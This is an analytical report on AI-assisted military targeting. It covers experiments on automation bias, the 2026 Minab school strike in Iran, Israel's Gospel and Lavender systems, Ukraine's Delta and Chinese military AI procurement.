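In the largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which these features were partly or fully hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and its source was described as either extensively tested or still being tested.

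People who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But much of the advice was correct, so these rates measure how much people relied on the AI and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much.

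Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

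West Point's training may explain the difference, but other factors may too. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of advice, whether an AI or a person, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Relying on such a description would be sensible in a headquarters with accurate test reports.

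The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, and they report 516 such rounds for the cadets. But the design would have produced only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions), and random advice should contradict people only about half the time. The count therefore probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. If so, the paper greatly overstates aversion. It may also understate automation bias, because advice that matches a person's wrong answer cannot mislead them into changing it.

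*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to real targeting by using a replica of a system used to select targets. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that giving participants more detailed information removed the difference in approval between the two sources.

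This study is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It does not show whether they notice the machine's mistakes, since someone can distrust software in general and still approve the wrong building as a target. Shereshevsky himself calls for caution about a single study.

Dobos and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused wrong decisions. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching or passing friendly soldiers, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those a vision model produces. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one series, cadets made far more wrong decisions when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, and even correct labels did not significantly help them.

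With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The cadets also knew the labels might be wrong and could see the stranger for themselves. An officer reviewing a building that software has linked to a militant doesn't have that direct view.

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked senior American officers at two war colleges to rate their trust in AI in nine imagined wartime scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more if people kept some control, if it was collecting intelligence rather than carrying out strikes, and if international rules covered it.

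These preferences are sensible, but the survey did not involve watching anyone check a recommendation. Lushenko also reports that officers question the merits of human-machine teaming (2024, in *Trust but verify*) and can approve the use of technologies they do not trust (2023, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). A headquarters could therefore adopt a system that its staff distrust and might ignore even when it is right.

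### From the laboratory to a headquarters

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) is about robots, but its distinction between military tasks that resemble civilian ones and those that don't is useful here too. Searching for survivors after a disaster is similar enough to military surveillance that findings from one should carry over well to the other. Results from calm civilian settings are a poor guide to other military work, which involves poor communications, injuries and unusual stress, and during which a team leader may be killed.

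Several features of the experiments also made errors easier to catch than they would be in a headquarters. In the aircraft tests, the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas staff using a system that is right 95% of the time have much less reason to stay alert. Participants made about ten decisions rather than hundreds, and nobody was waiting for them to finish. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice. On the other hand, no lives depended on the result, and the Israeli findings suggest that people become warier of software as the possible harm grows. The experiments show that soldiers do not always defer to machines, but nobody knows how often tired reviewers miss errors when they check hundreds of targets in a day.

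### A target every 86 seconds

At the rate of the first day in Iran, one team reviewing 1,000 targets in turn would have 86 seconds for each (86,400 ÷ 1,000). A longer review requires more teams:

| Review time per target | Review work per day | Teams needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 |

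Keeping 21 teams at work round the clock takes 63 teams on eight-hour shifts. If each team has an analyst, a targeteer and a legal adviser, that is 189 people, compared with the 20 who ran the 18th Airborne Corps's whole targeting cell in exercises.

A high strike rate alone does not prove that review was careless. Targets that staff vetted before the war, like many of those struck on the first day, need less time. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 need only a three-minute check that nothing has changed, and 100 are new and need half an hour each. Total review time falls to 95 hours, which four teams can finish in a day. The whole campaign averaged about 105 dynamic targets a day, and three teams could review each of those for half an hour.

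Targets do not arrive evenly. If each review takes 30 minutes, three teams can review six targets in an hour, so if 20 appear in that hour, the other 14 have to wait. A 30-minute review is also too long for a launcher that will be in the open for only 12 minutes. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that deliberation shrinks when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Press reports, which others dispute, described reviews of about 20 seconds in Gaza.

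More strikes also mean more mistakes unless the error rate falls. If 2 per cent of strikes hit something they should not:

*100 strikes × 2% = 2 errors; 1,000 strikes × 2% = 20 errors*

A headquarters that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate to a tenth, for example from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, to keep the number of errors the same. An error may mean striking an empty shed or, as in Minab in Iran, a school.

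The error rate may even rise if the extra volume leaves less time for each review. Suppose, using invented rates, that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and that careful reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors while hurried ones catch 40 per cent. Careful review of 100 recommendations would miss two errors, while hurried review of 1,000 would miss 60, or thirty times the errors from ten times the volume. Software that makes fewer mistakes than human analysts would improve the result. A faster campaign might also attack the same total number of targets in fewer days, in which case errors would happen sooner but not more often per target.

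The number of targets affects judgement even when every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not attack everything. Shereshevsky contrasts a human staff that finds 100 targets in a year with software that produces 50 a day, about 180 times as many. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany fear that having so many targets will weaken restraint. Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

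### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers more than a confidence score helps. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI provided explanations, but the comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could account for it. In the Israeli study, explanatory information reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But reducing aversion also makes people readier to approve the software's recommendations, which helps only when the software is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust.

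Human judgement probably depends a lot on what reviewers see. The software's own explanation may merely sound convincing, but an officer can check the claim independently against the original image and its date. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs prompt people to question and verify the output.

Asking for a human judgement first should reduce anchoring, since reviewers commit to an answer before they know the machine's. In the aircraft experiments, every participant judged first, and most resisted bad advice. But no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show that the order made the difference. The method would also take too long for the thousands of plans that some DASH tools produced in an hour. A headquarters could use it for a random sample of plans and for the strikes most likely to harm civilians.

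Supervisors could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known false targets in the queue, blocking them from reaching a weapon, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but more informative than anything a headquarters has published. None of the experiments described here tested whether planted cases also keep people alert.

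They did not test a second reviewer either. If each reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors and they work independently, together they catch 96 per cent. If both look at the same misleading image, the second may catch no errors that the first missed, as with the two sensors that mistook the same lorry for a launcher. A second review also doubles the number of teams needed, from 21 to 42 in the example above. If either reviewer can block a strike and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of valid targets, together they may wrongly reject up to 19 per cent.

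Somewhat better evidence supports giving people and software separate parts of a task instead of having both judge the whole. In the 2026 analysis, this division was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The 2024 analysis included only three such experiments, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In targeting, software might search the imagery and measure the vehicles, while an officer who has not yet seen a recommendation to strike finds out who is using the building next door.

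## Why did an AI-supported campaign strike a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The US target database still listed the building as part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for about ten years. The outdated entry explains how the school could end up on a target list, but accounts disagree about why nobody took it off, especially about whether people relied too much on AI.

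### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many pupils were still at the Minab school when the missiles hit. The provincial governor, cited by Amnesty International (2026), put the strike at 10.45. Witnesses cited by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks harm to civilians, put it between 11.16 and 11.20. The later time fits better with the first reports on social media, which appeared shortly after 11.30.

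Airwars counts at least two missiles, and Iran's education ministry counts three. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, somebody had chosen the school's coordinates, and the school was not hit by a missile that missed the base or damaged by the blast from an attack next door.

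Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the maximum death toll at 168. The local prosecutor's count, announced in April and also based on names, is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. It replaced an earlier official figure of 168, which many articles still repeat. The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives at least 175, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* gives nearly 200, but neither figure comes with a list of names.

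### How the old entry survived

The entry may originally have been accurate. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base were in the same compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school.

Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the target database, labelled the school a target and passed that information to Central Command. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says an automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Minab entry was not an isolated case, since some of the target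 data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the target database, and the note never reached commanders. A US official told AP that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the entry.

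The Decoder reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. The age of the imagery cannot fully explain the strike, because images from about 2019 should already have shown the fence and the separate entrance. Newer images would have helped only if someone had compared them with images from before the fence was built, or had looked at them and asked what the building was for.

Senior commanders also received warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, officials told CNN that the commanders ignored these warnings for "expediency" and that this decision led directly to the strike.

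Target vetting, an optional step in American procedure that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, could also have caught the error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

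Military experts who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said people would also have reviewed the targets 24 to 48 hours before the attack. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer to compare the images more closely. But a reviewer whose file described the building as military, and who had no older image to compare with the new one, had little reason to find it odd.

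Lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking this target. Two teams working eight-hour days could have given each of the first day's 1,000 targets a half-hour check in about a month, and General Caine said the planning had gone on for longer than that. The full list surely had more than 1,000 targets, and some sites would have needed more than half an hour. But a commander who wanted the old entries checked could probably have had most of them checked, which fits CNN's account of a choice made for convenience.

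### People, software or procedure?

Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They blamed the analysts who built the target lists. They said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Anonymous officials likewise told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Both reports date from March, before the investigators submitted their findings.

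In September Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts, according to Erfan's newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The summary's title overstates its text by naming only AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

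These accounts can be reconciled. Suppose the database held 5,000 possible targets in Iran and Maven ranked them to find the 1,000 that mattered most on the first day. People would have made the mistake in the entry, possibly years before Maven existed, and the software would have moved the school up the list because nothing in the data marked the entry as doubtful. "Recommended" could mean only that, or it could mean that Maven proposed the building based on new sensor data, which would be a much worse failure of the software.

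"Overreliance" is just as vague. Reviewers may have assumed that a target on Maven's screen had already been checked for old data, which would be a case of automation bias. Or their superiors may have assigned analysts' work to Maven, leaving nobody to do it by hand. Training reviewers might help with automation bias but would do little about the lack of analysts.

Researchers have disagreed about such labels before. Crootof cites the USS Vincennes's downing of an airliner as a case of automation bias, because the ship's Aegis system displayed the airliner with the symbol for a fighter, but Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of a crew rejecting correct information from a machine.

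Crootof blames what she calls a "deeply flawed decision-making process" for selecting targets, rather than the software or individual analysts. On this view, AI makes a poor process more dangerous by speeding up its mistakes, but removing the AI would not fix the process.

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Staff without AI would have attacked the school too, and other old entries contain similar mistakes | An audit of old entries, including sites that nobody attacked |
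| Overreliance on AI | Reviewers checked a target less carefully if Maven had put it forward | Maven's logs, if they record which images reviewers opened and for how long |
| Poor decision process | Mistakes are common wherever checks are optional or understaffed, with or without AI | Error rates at commands with stronger and weaker checks |

The strongest public evidence is for old data. The 2019 note and the unconnected databases are specific facts reported by more than one news organisation, and both predate the Maven Smart System's rapid growth. They also support Crootof's argument, since an organisation that loses an analyst's correction for seven years has a poor process almost by definition. The ignored warnings and the optional vetting are further evidence of a poor process.

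The only evidence so far for overreliance on AI is what unnamed officials have said about an unpublished report. They may well be right, and they have presumably seen more than outsiders have. But no public evidence shows that a reviewer trusted information from Maven that they would have doubted in a printed list. The retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but all three explanations assume this, so his remark does not help to choose between them.

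### The people whose job was to prevent this

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and later hired about 166 people to carry it out, according to Crootof. That year Congress also had the Pentagon create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists other checks that US forces had adopted in recent years, such as using several intelligence sources and having teams advise on the civilians around a target.

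Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in 2025, reversed much of this. Crootof writes that the Pentagon eliminated the positions and closed the institutions, while AP says Hegseth "slashed" the centre's size. Wes Bryant, who ran the centre's assessments of civilian harm, says the cuts ended its work on updating the no-strike lists. A correct entry for the school on the no-strike list could have stopped the attack, even with a wrong entry in the target database.

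A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The dates only partly support this. The analyst's note had already gone unnoticed for more than five years when Hegseth took office, and Bryant says everyone knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked at the centre. The larger staff before the cuts also failed to find the school. The mistake predated the cuts, but they removed people who might have caught it in the last year before the war, when planners were presumably looking hardest at Iran.

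### Could AI have caught the mistake?

Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and Albergotti writes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

Such a tool would raise many false alarms, but they would be cheap. Suppose that five of 1,000 planned targets are really schools or clinics, and that the tool flags four of those five along with 10 per cent of the genuine targets:

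*4 + (995 × 10%) ≈ 104 sites to check*

Only about 4 per cent of the alarms would be correct, a lower share than for the launcher detector in the earlier example. But at half an hour each, all 104 checks would take 52 hours, instead of 500 for the whole list. The alarms would still miss one school or clinic. An enemy could also put false schools on a public map, which is a reason to have a person investigate each mismatch instead of dropping the target automatically.

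Comparing satellite images might also have worked, if someone had chosen the right pair. Software comparing images from 2019 and 2026 might have marked nothing of interest, because the fence would have been in both. To show the fence as a change, it would have needed an image from about 2013, when the building still belonged to the base. The comparison should therefore start from the image used to label an entry, however old, but many old entries may not record which image that was.

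A language model could have searched for the analyst's note, since checking thousands of remarks for any that contradict a target's label is tedious for people and well suited to such a model. But the model would have needed access to the tool that held the note. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. An AI system that could read only the target database would have seen the Minab site listed as military, as the planners did.

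Software could provide a simpler safeguard, without AI, by blocking any target whose entry nobody had confirmed within a set period, such as 90 days. This would have forced another review of the Minab building, but that review might not have caught the error. Staff had already reviewed the building several times, and a recent confirmation date would have made a wrong label seem more trustworthy. The rule would work only if reviewers had to record fresh evidence of what the building was used for.

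Albergotti even writes that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of error. Nobody has published a test of this claim, although one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant known schools and clinics in a list of military sites, then count how many the software finds and how many false alarms it raises.

The military did not use AI in this way partly because computers compared images only after a person had noticed something wrong, and that was the step that failed. The military had also used its AI mainly on unknown and moving targets, where the gain in speed is most obvious. Few people pushed for checking old entries. Shanahan called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon announced an initiative for AI agents after the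 Los Angeles Times report, which moves towards automated checks.

### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

Within two weeks of the strike, the preliminary findings were that the old coordinates were to blame, and Hegseth announced a formal investigation. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted findings to the command in April. According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. This is the closest the military has come to accepting responsibility. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike.

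In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, sources told CNN that the military had not ordered a DIA review of all the intelligence around the strike, although such a review almost always follows a noteworthy attack. One source said this was because the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites. CNN also reported that Central Command let only a few officers see the interviews with those involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have learned from them.

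The UN mission announced in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, but Washington rejected the finding. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon would not publish its own report before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) by Crust News, a small outlet relaying Bloomberg. The Pentagon's report had been almost finished for months.

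By early December, after the elections, the Pentagon had apparently still not released it. In November the law professors Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) discussed American accountability without it in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details of the operation in less than a month.

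## What do Israel, Ukraine and China show?

On the public evidence, an old database entry and missed checks were more to blame in Minab than the software that ranked the targets. Israel, Ukraine and China want similar software for different purposes. Israel has used it to draw up lists of people and buildings to bomb, and Ukraine uses it to let small units share what their drones see. China, as far as outsiders can tell, is still mostly buying prototypes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group all three countries' systems together because each gathers intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets.

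### Gospel and Lavender

Journalists revealed two Israeli programs during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack, dozens in a single day according to Common Dreams. Lavender marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to The Conversation, a third program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts the military when a marked person goes home, often to their family.

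Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Fortune (2024) reports that it gave people a score from 1 to 100. Somebody had to choose the cut-off, as with a detector's threshold, so the length of the list was partly a human decision.

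The intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that 90 per cent were correct, according to Ynetnews. The army then approved extensive use of the system. If the sample was typical and the unit could tell who belonged to an armed group, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly.

Officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). At that speed, five officers working 41 hours each could approve all 37,000 names. Spending half an hour on each name would take 90 times as long. The check was also very weak, because it could only catch mistakes in which the target was a woman.

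The short reviews came from how the army used the software, not from the software itself. +972 Magazine reports that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. Ynetnews, relaying the officers' testimonies, quotes one who said that superiors constantly pressed for more targets. This may be why the accounts differ from the 2026 experiments, in which Israeli military personnel were warier of software than of human intelligence officers. The experiments tested what participants thought of the source, without pressure to produce more targets.

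### "Simply a database"

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They described Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people whom the army may attack. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and their procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

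Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree, since in both a computer gathers intelligence about suspected members of armed groups and a person has to approve what follows. The army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what people did in the first weeks, so both accounts could be accurate if practice fell short of the directives.

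The accounts contradict each other on whether the software is only a database. A database can record that a phone number appears in two files, but a program that scores people on how likely they are to be militants makes a prediction, whatever the army calls it. Access to the software, or to its records of who reviewed what, could settle the matter, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully check the claims without it. The paper still judges that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

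Researchers writing in 2026 still classify Gospel and Lavender as AI decision support, despite the denial. But they cite the earlier reporting, so their classification adds little independent confirmation.

### How much did the rules matter?

Fortune reported that the officers also said the army decided to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior operative, and that it tended to bomb people at home. The IDF say they make no such categorical assessments and deny having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

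If the officers are right, the limit mattered far more than Lavender's error rate. The table shows the most deaths that different limits would allow in 100 strikes, each aimed at one person. Many strikes would kill fewer people than the limit allows.

| People marked wrongly | Other civilian deaths allowed per strike | Wrongly marked people killed | Other civilians killed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
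| 10% | 15 | 10 | 1,500 |
| None | 15 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Perfect software would save the ten people Lavender had wrongly marked. If the army cancelled those ten strikes instead of choosing new targets, up to 150 of the other deaths would also be prevented. Lowering the limit from 15 to one would prevent up to 1,400.

The software still contributes to the harm because it helps determine how many strikes are possible. That number, multiplied by the deaths the rules allow per strike, gives the total deaths allowed. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says the systems could generate more targets in a day than people could in a year. The same limit of 15 would have allowed far fewer deaths if applied to a few hundred names that analysts had compiled by hand.

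Applying the limit also depended on software. Fortune reports that some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building. If a program counts eight civilians in a house that holds 25, a strike can appear to meet a limit of 15 when it actually exceeds it.

### How a sighting reaches Delta

Ukraine's Delta began as a way to get target locations from drones to the artillery faster. In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. The drones found targets, but the locations reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. The group's solution was a shared digital map, which NATO helped pay for. The army resisted it for years and kept using paper maps, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from Ukrainian command posts (Méheut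 and Konovalova, 2026).

That changed with the Russian invasion of 2022. One of the group's founders, working in a headquarters in nearly encircled Kyiv, used Delta to combine intelligence reports with tips from civilians who had watched tanks pass their houses. Within days, Ukrainian troops were attacking the weak points this revealed. Drone video was still improvised, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes soldiers setting up simple streams from commercial drones.

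In August 2025 Ukraine's defence minister ordered the forces at every level to exchange operational data only through Delta, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). Janes noted that another map program, Kropyva, was also popular, and that it was unclear when Delta would be fully in place.

James Andreasen, an American Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the mission that supports Ukraine, describes Delta's workflow for the Modern War Institute. An operator watches about 30 live drone feeds in a program called Vezha, while an AI platform called Avengers searches many more feeds and displays an alert when it finds a probable vehicle. The operator looks at the image, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or just "unknown", and publishes it to the map.

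Everyone with permission now sees the same record of the sighting, with the coordinates, time, image and name of the person or crew that reported it. An analyst can correct the target type while a drone crew keeps watching and a strike crew checks whether the target is in range. Anyone in doubt can message whoever reported the sighting. The local commander can usually order the attack without asking a higher headquarters, which can still see what is happening and step in.

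Radio intercepts and satellite images go onto the same map. It is less clear how allied intelligence gets there. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 China Military Online article on the Maven Smart System, cites foreign media reports that American forces processed reconnaissance data outside Ukraine, removed sensitive details and passed on the positions of Russian artillery, supply hubs and command posts.

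Delta also records each target's history. One officer showed the Times reporters a Russian howitzer on the map, with the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks and the units that had carried them out. This history can keep the next unit from wasting drones on a gun that is already disabled. In another case, Delta combined several sightings that meant little on their own and revealed a hidden artillery crew.

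### Twenty minutes to five

A battalion chief of staff told the Times that artillery once took at least 20 minutes to open fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now takes three to five. This is one officer's estimate, and better radios or more guns may have contributed to the improvement.

The officer counts from when a unit reports the target, after it has been found, so the time was saved in passing on the location, choosing a weapon and getting permission. The software that finds vehicles in video therefore can't explain the improvement. Shared data and local authority to attack are more likely causes.

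The detector saves time earlier, when people would otherwise have to watch thousands of screens. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that it recognises 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in the video, in about 2.2 seconds. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*, which gives the same figures, adds that detection at night was still in development. If two drones film the same truck and their misses are independent, the chance that the software finds it in at least one video rises to 91 per cent:

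*1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent*

If the truck is under camouflage netting, both may miss it. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms, so outsiders can't work out how many alerts an operator has to reject for each real vehicle.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that Delta handles more than 75,000 video streams a day and 8 million new map objects each month, or about three a second. Troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026. The announcement's title presents these as targets hit, but several drones may attack one soldier, and some miss. The 820,000 reports on the results of attacks that Delta collected over a year are a better measure because they record what happened afterwards. Neither the ministry nor Andreasen says how often crews attack the wrong target.

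These reports can also improve the software. Ukrainian developers train detectors on millions of hours of combat video. Footage of a burning vehicle can confirm what the vehicle was, but video could not confirm Lavender's labels in the same way.

AI for planning is less advanced. The ministry has built SPECTR, an assistant that answers questions using Delta's data, but in August 2026 commanders were only about to start testing it for planning attacks. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) describes another Ukrainian system, Marichka, which is meant to cut battle planning to minutes, though this is a goal rather than a measured result. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told UNITED24 Media that such systems must be able to justify the courses of action they propose.

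Ukrainian units using Delta have done well against Western forces in exercises. In Estonia in 2025, Ukrainian drone units inflicted heavy simulated losses on NATO formations. In Germany, according to Andreasen, a platoon-sized Ukrainian unit stopped an American armoured brigade. The Ukrainians also brought experienced crews and their own habits of command, so the exercises do not show how much Delta contributed. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* contrasts Delta, which grew from a single application that soldiers found useful, with the Pentagon's centrally managed plan to connect everything.

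### "Intelligentized" warfare

China's leaders divide the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) into three stages. Mechanization adds modern equipment, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other new technologies. CSET quotes a Chinese general who called the last stage a rare chance to "overtake on the curve", meaning to pass the United States while the technology changes.

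Much of AI's appeal is speed. PLA Daily (2021), the Chinese army's official newspaper, says the OODA loop took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and was almost instantaneous for drones in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. These figures probably exaggerate the change, because three days is the length of the American air tasking cycle, which planners still used in 2003, while ten minutes presumably describes the fastest attacks on targets that had just appeared.

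The best public evidence of what the PLA is buying comes from its own requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought software to predict how events will develop, and in another, a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, many of them for use against ships and submarines. A few covered damage assessment.

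A request shows that someone in the PLA wanted a product, not that a supplier delivered it or that a headquarters uses it. Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were prototypes. The advertisements exclude classified projects, so the PLA may have more advanced systems than those advertised. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, about 0.5 per cent. The two studies counted different things, so comparing them does not show how fast buying has grown.

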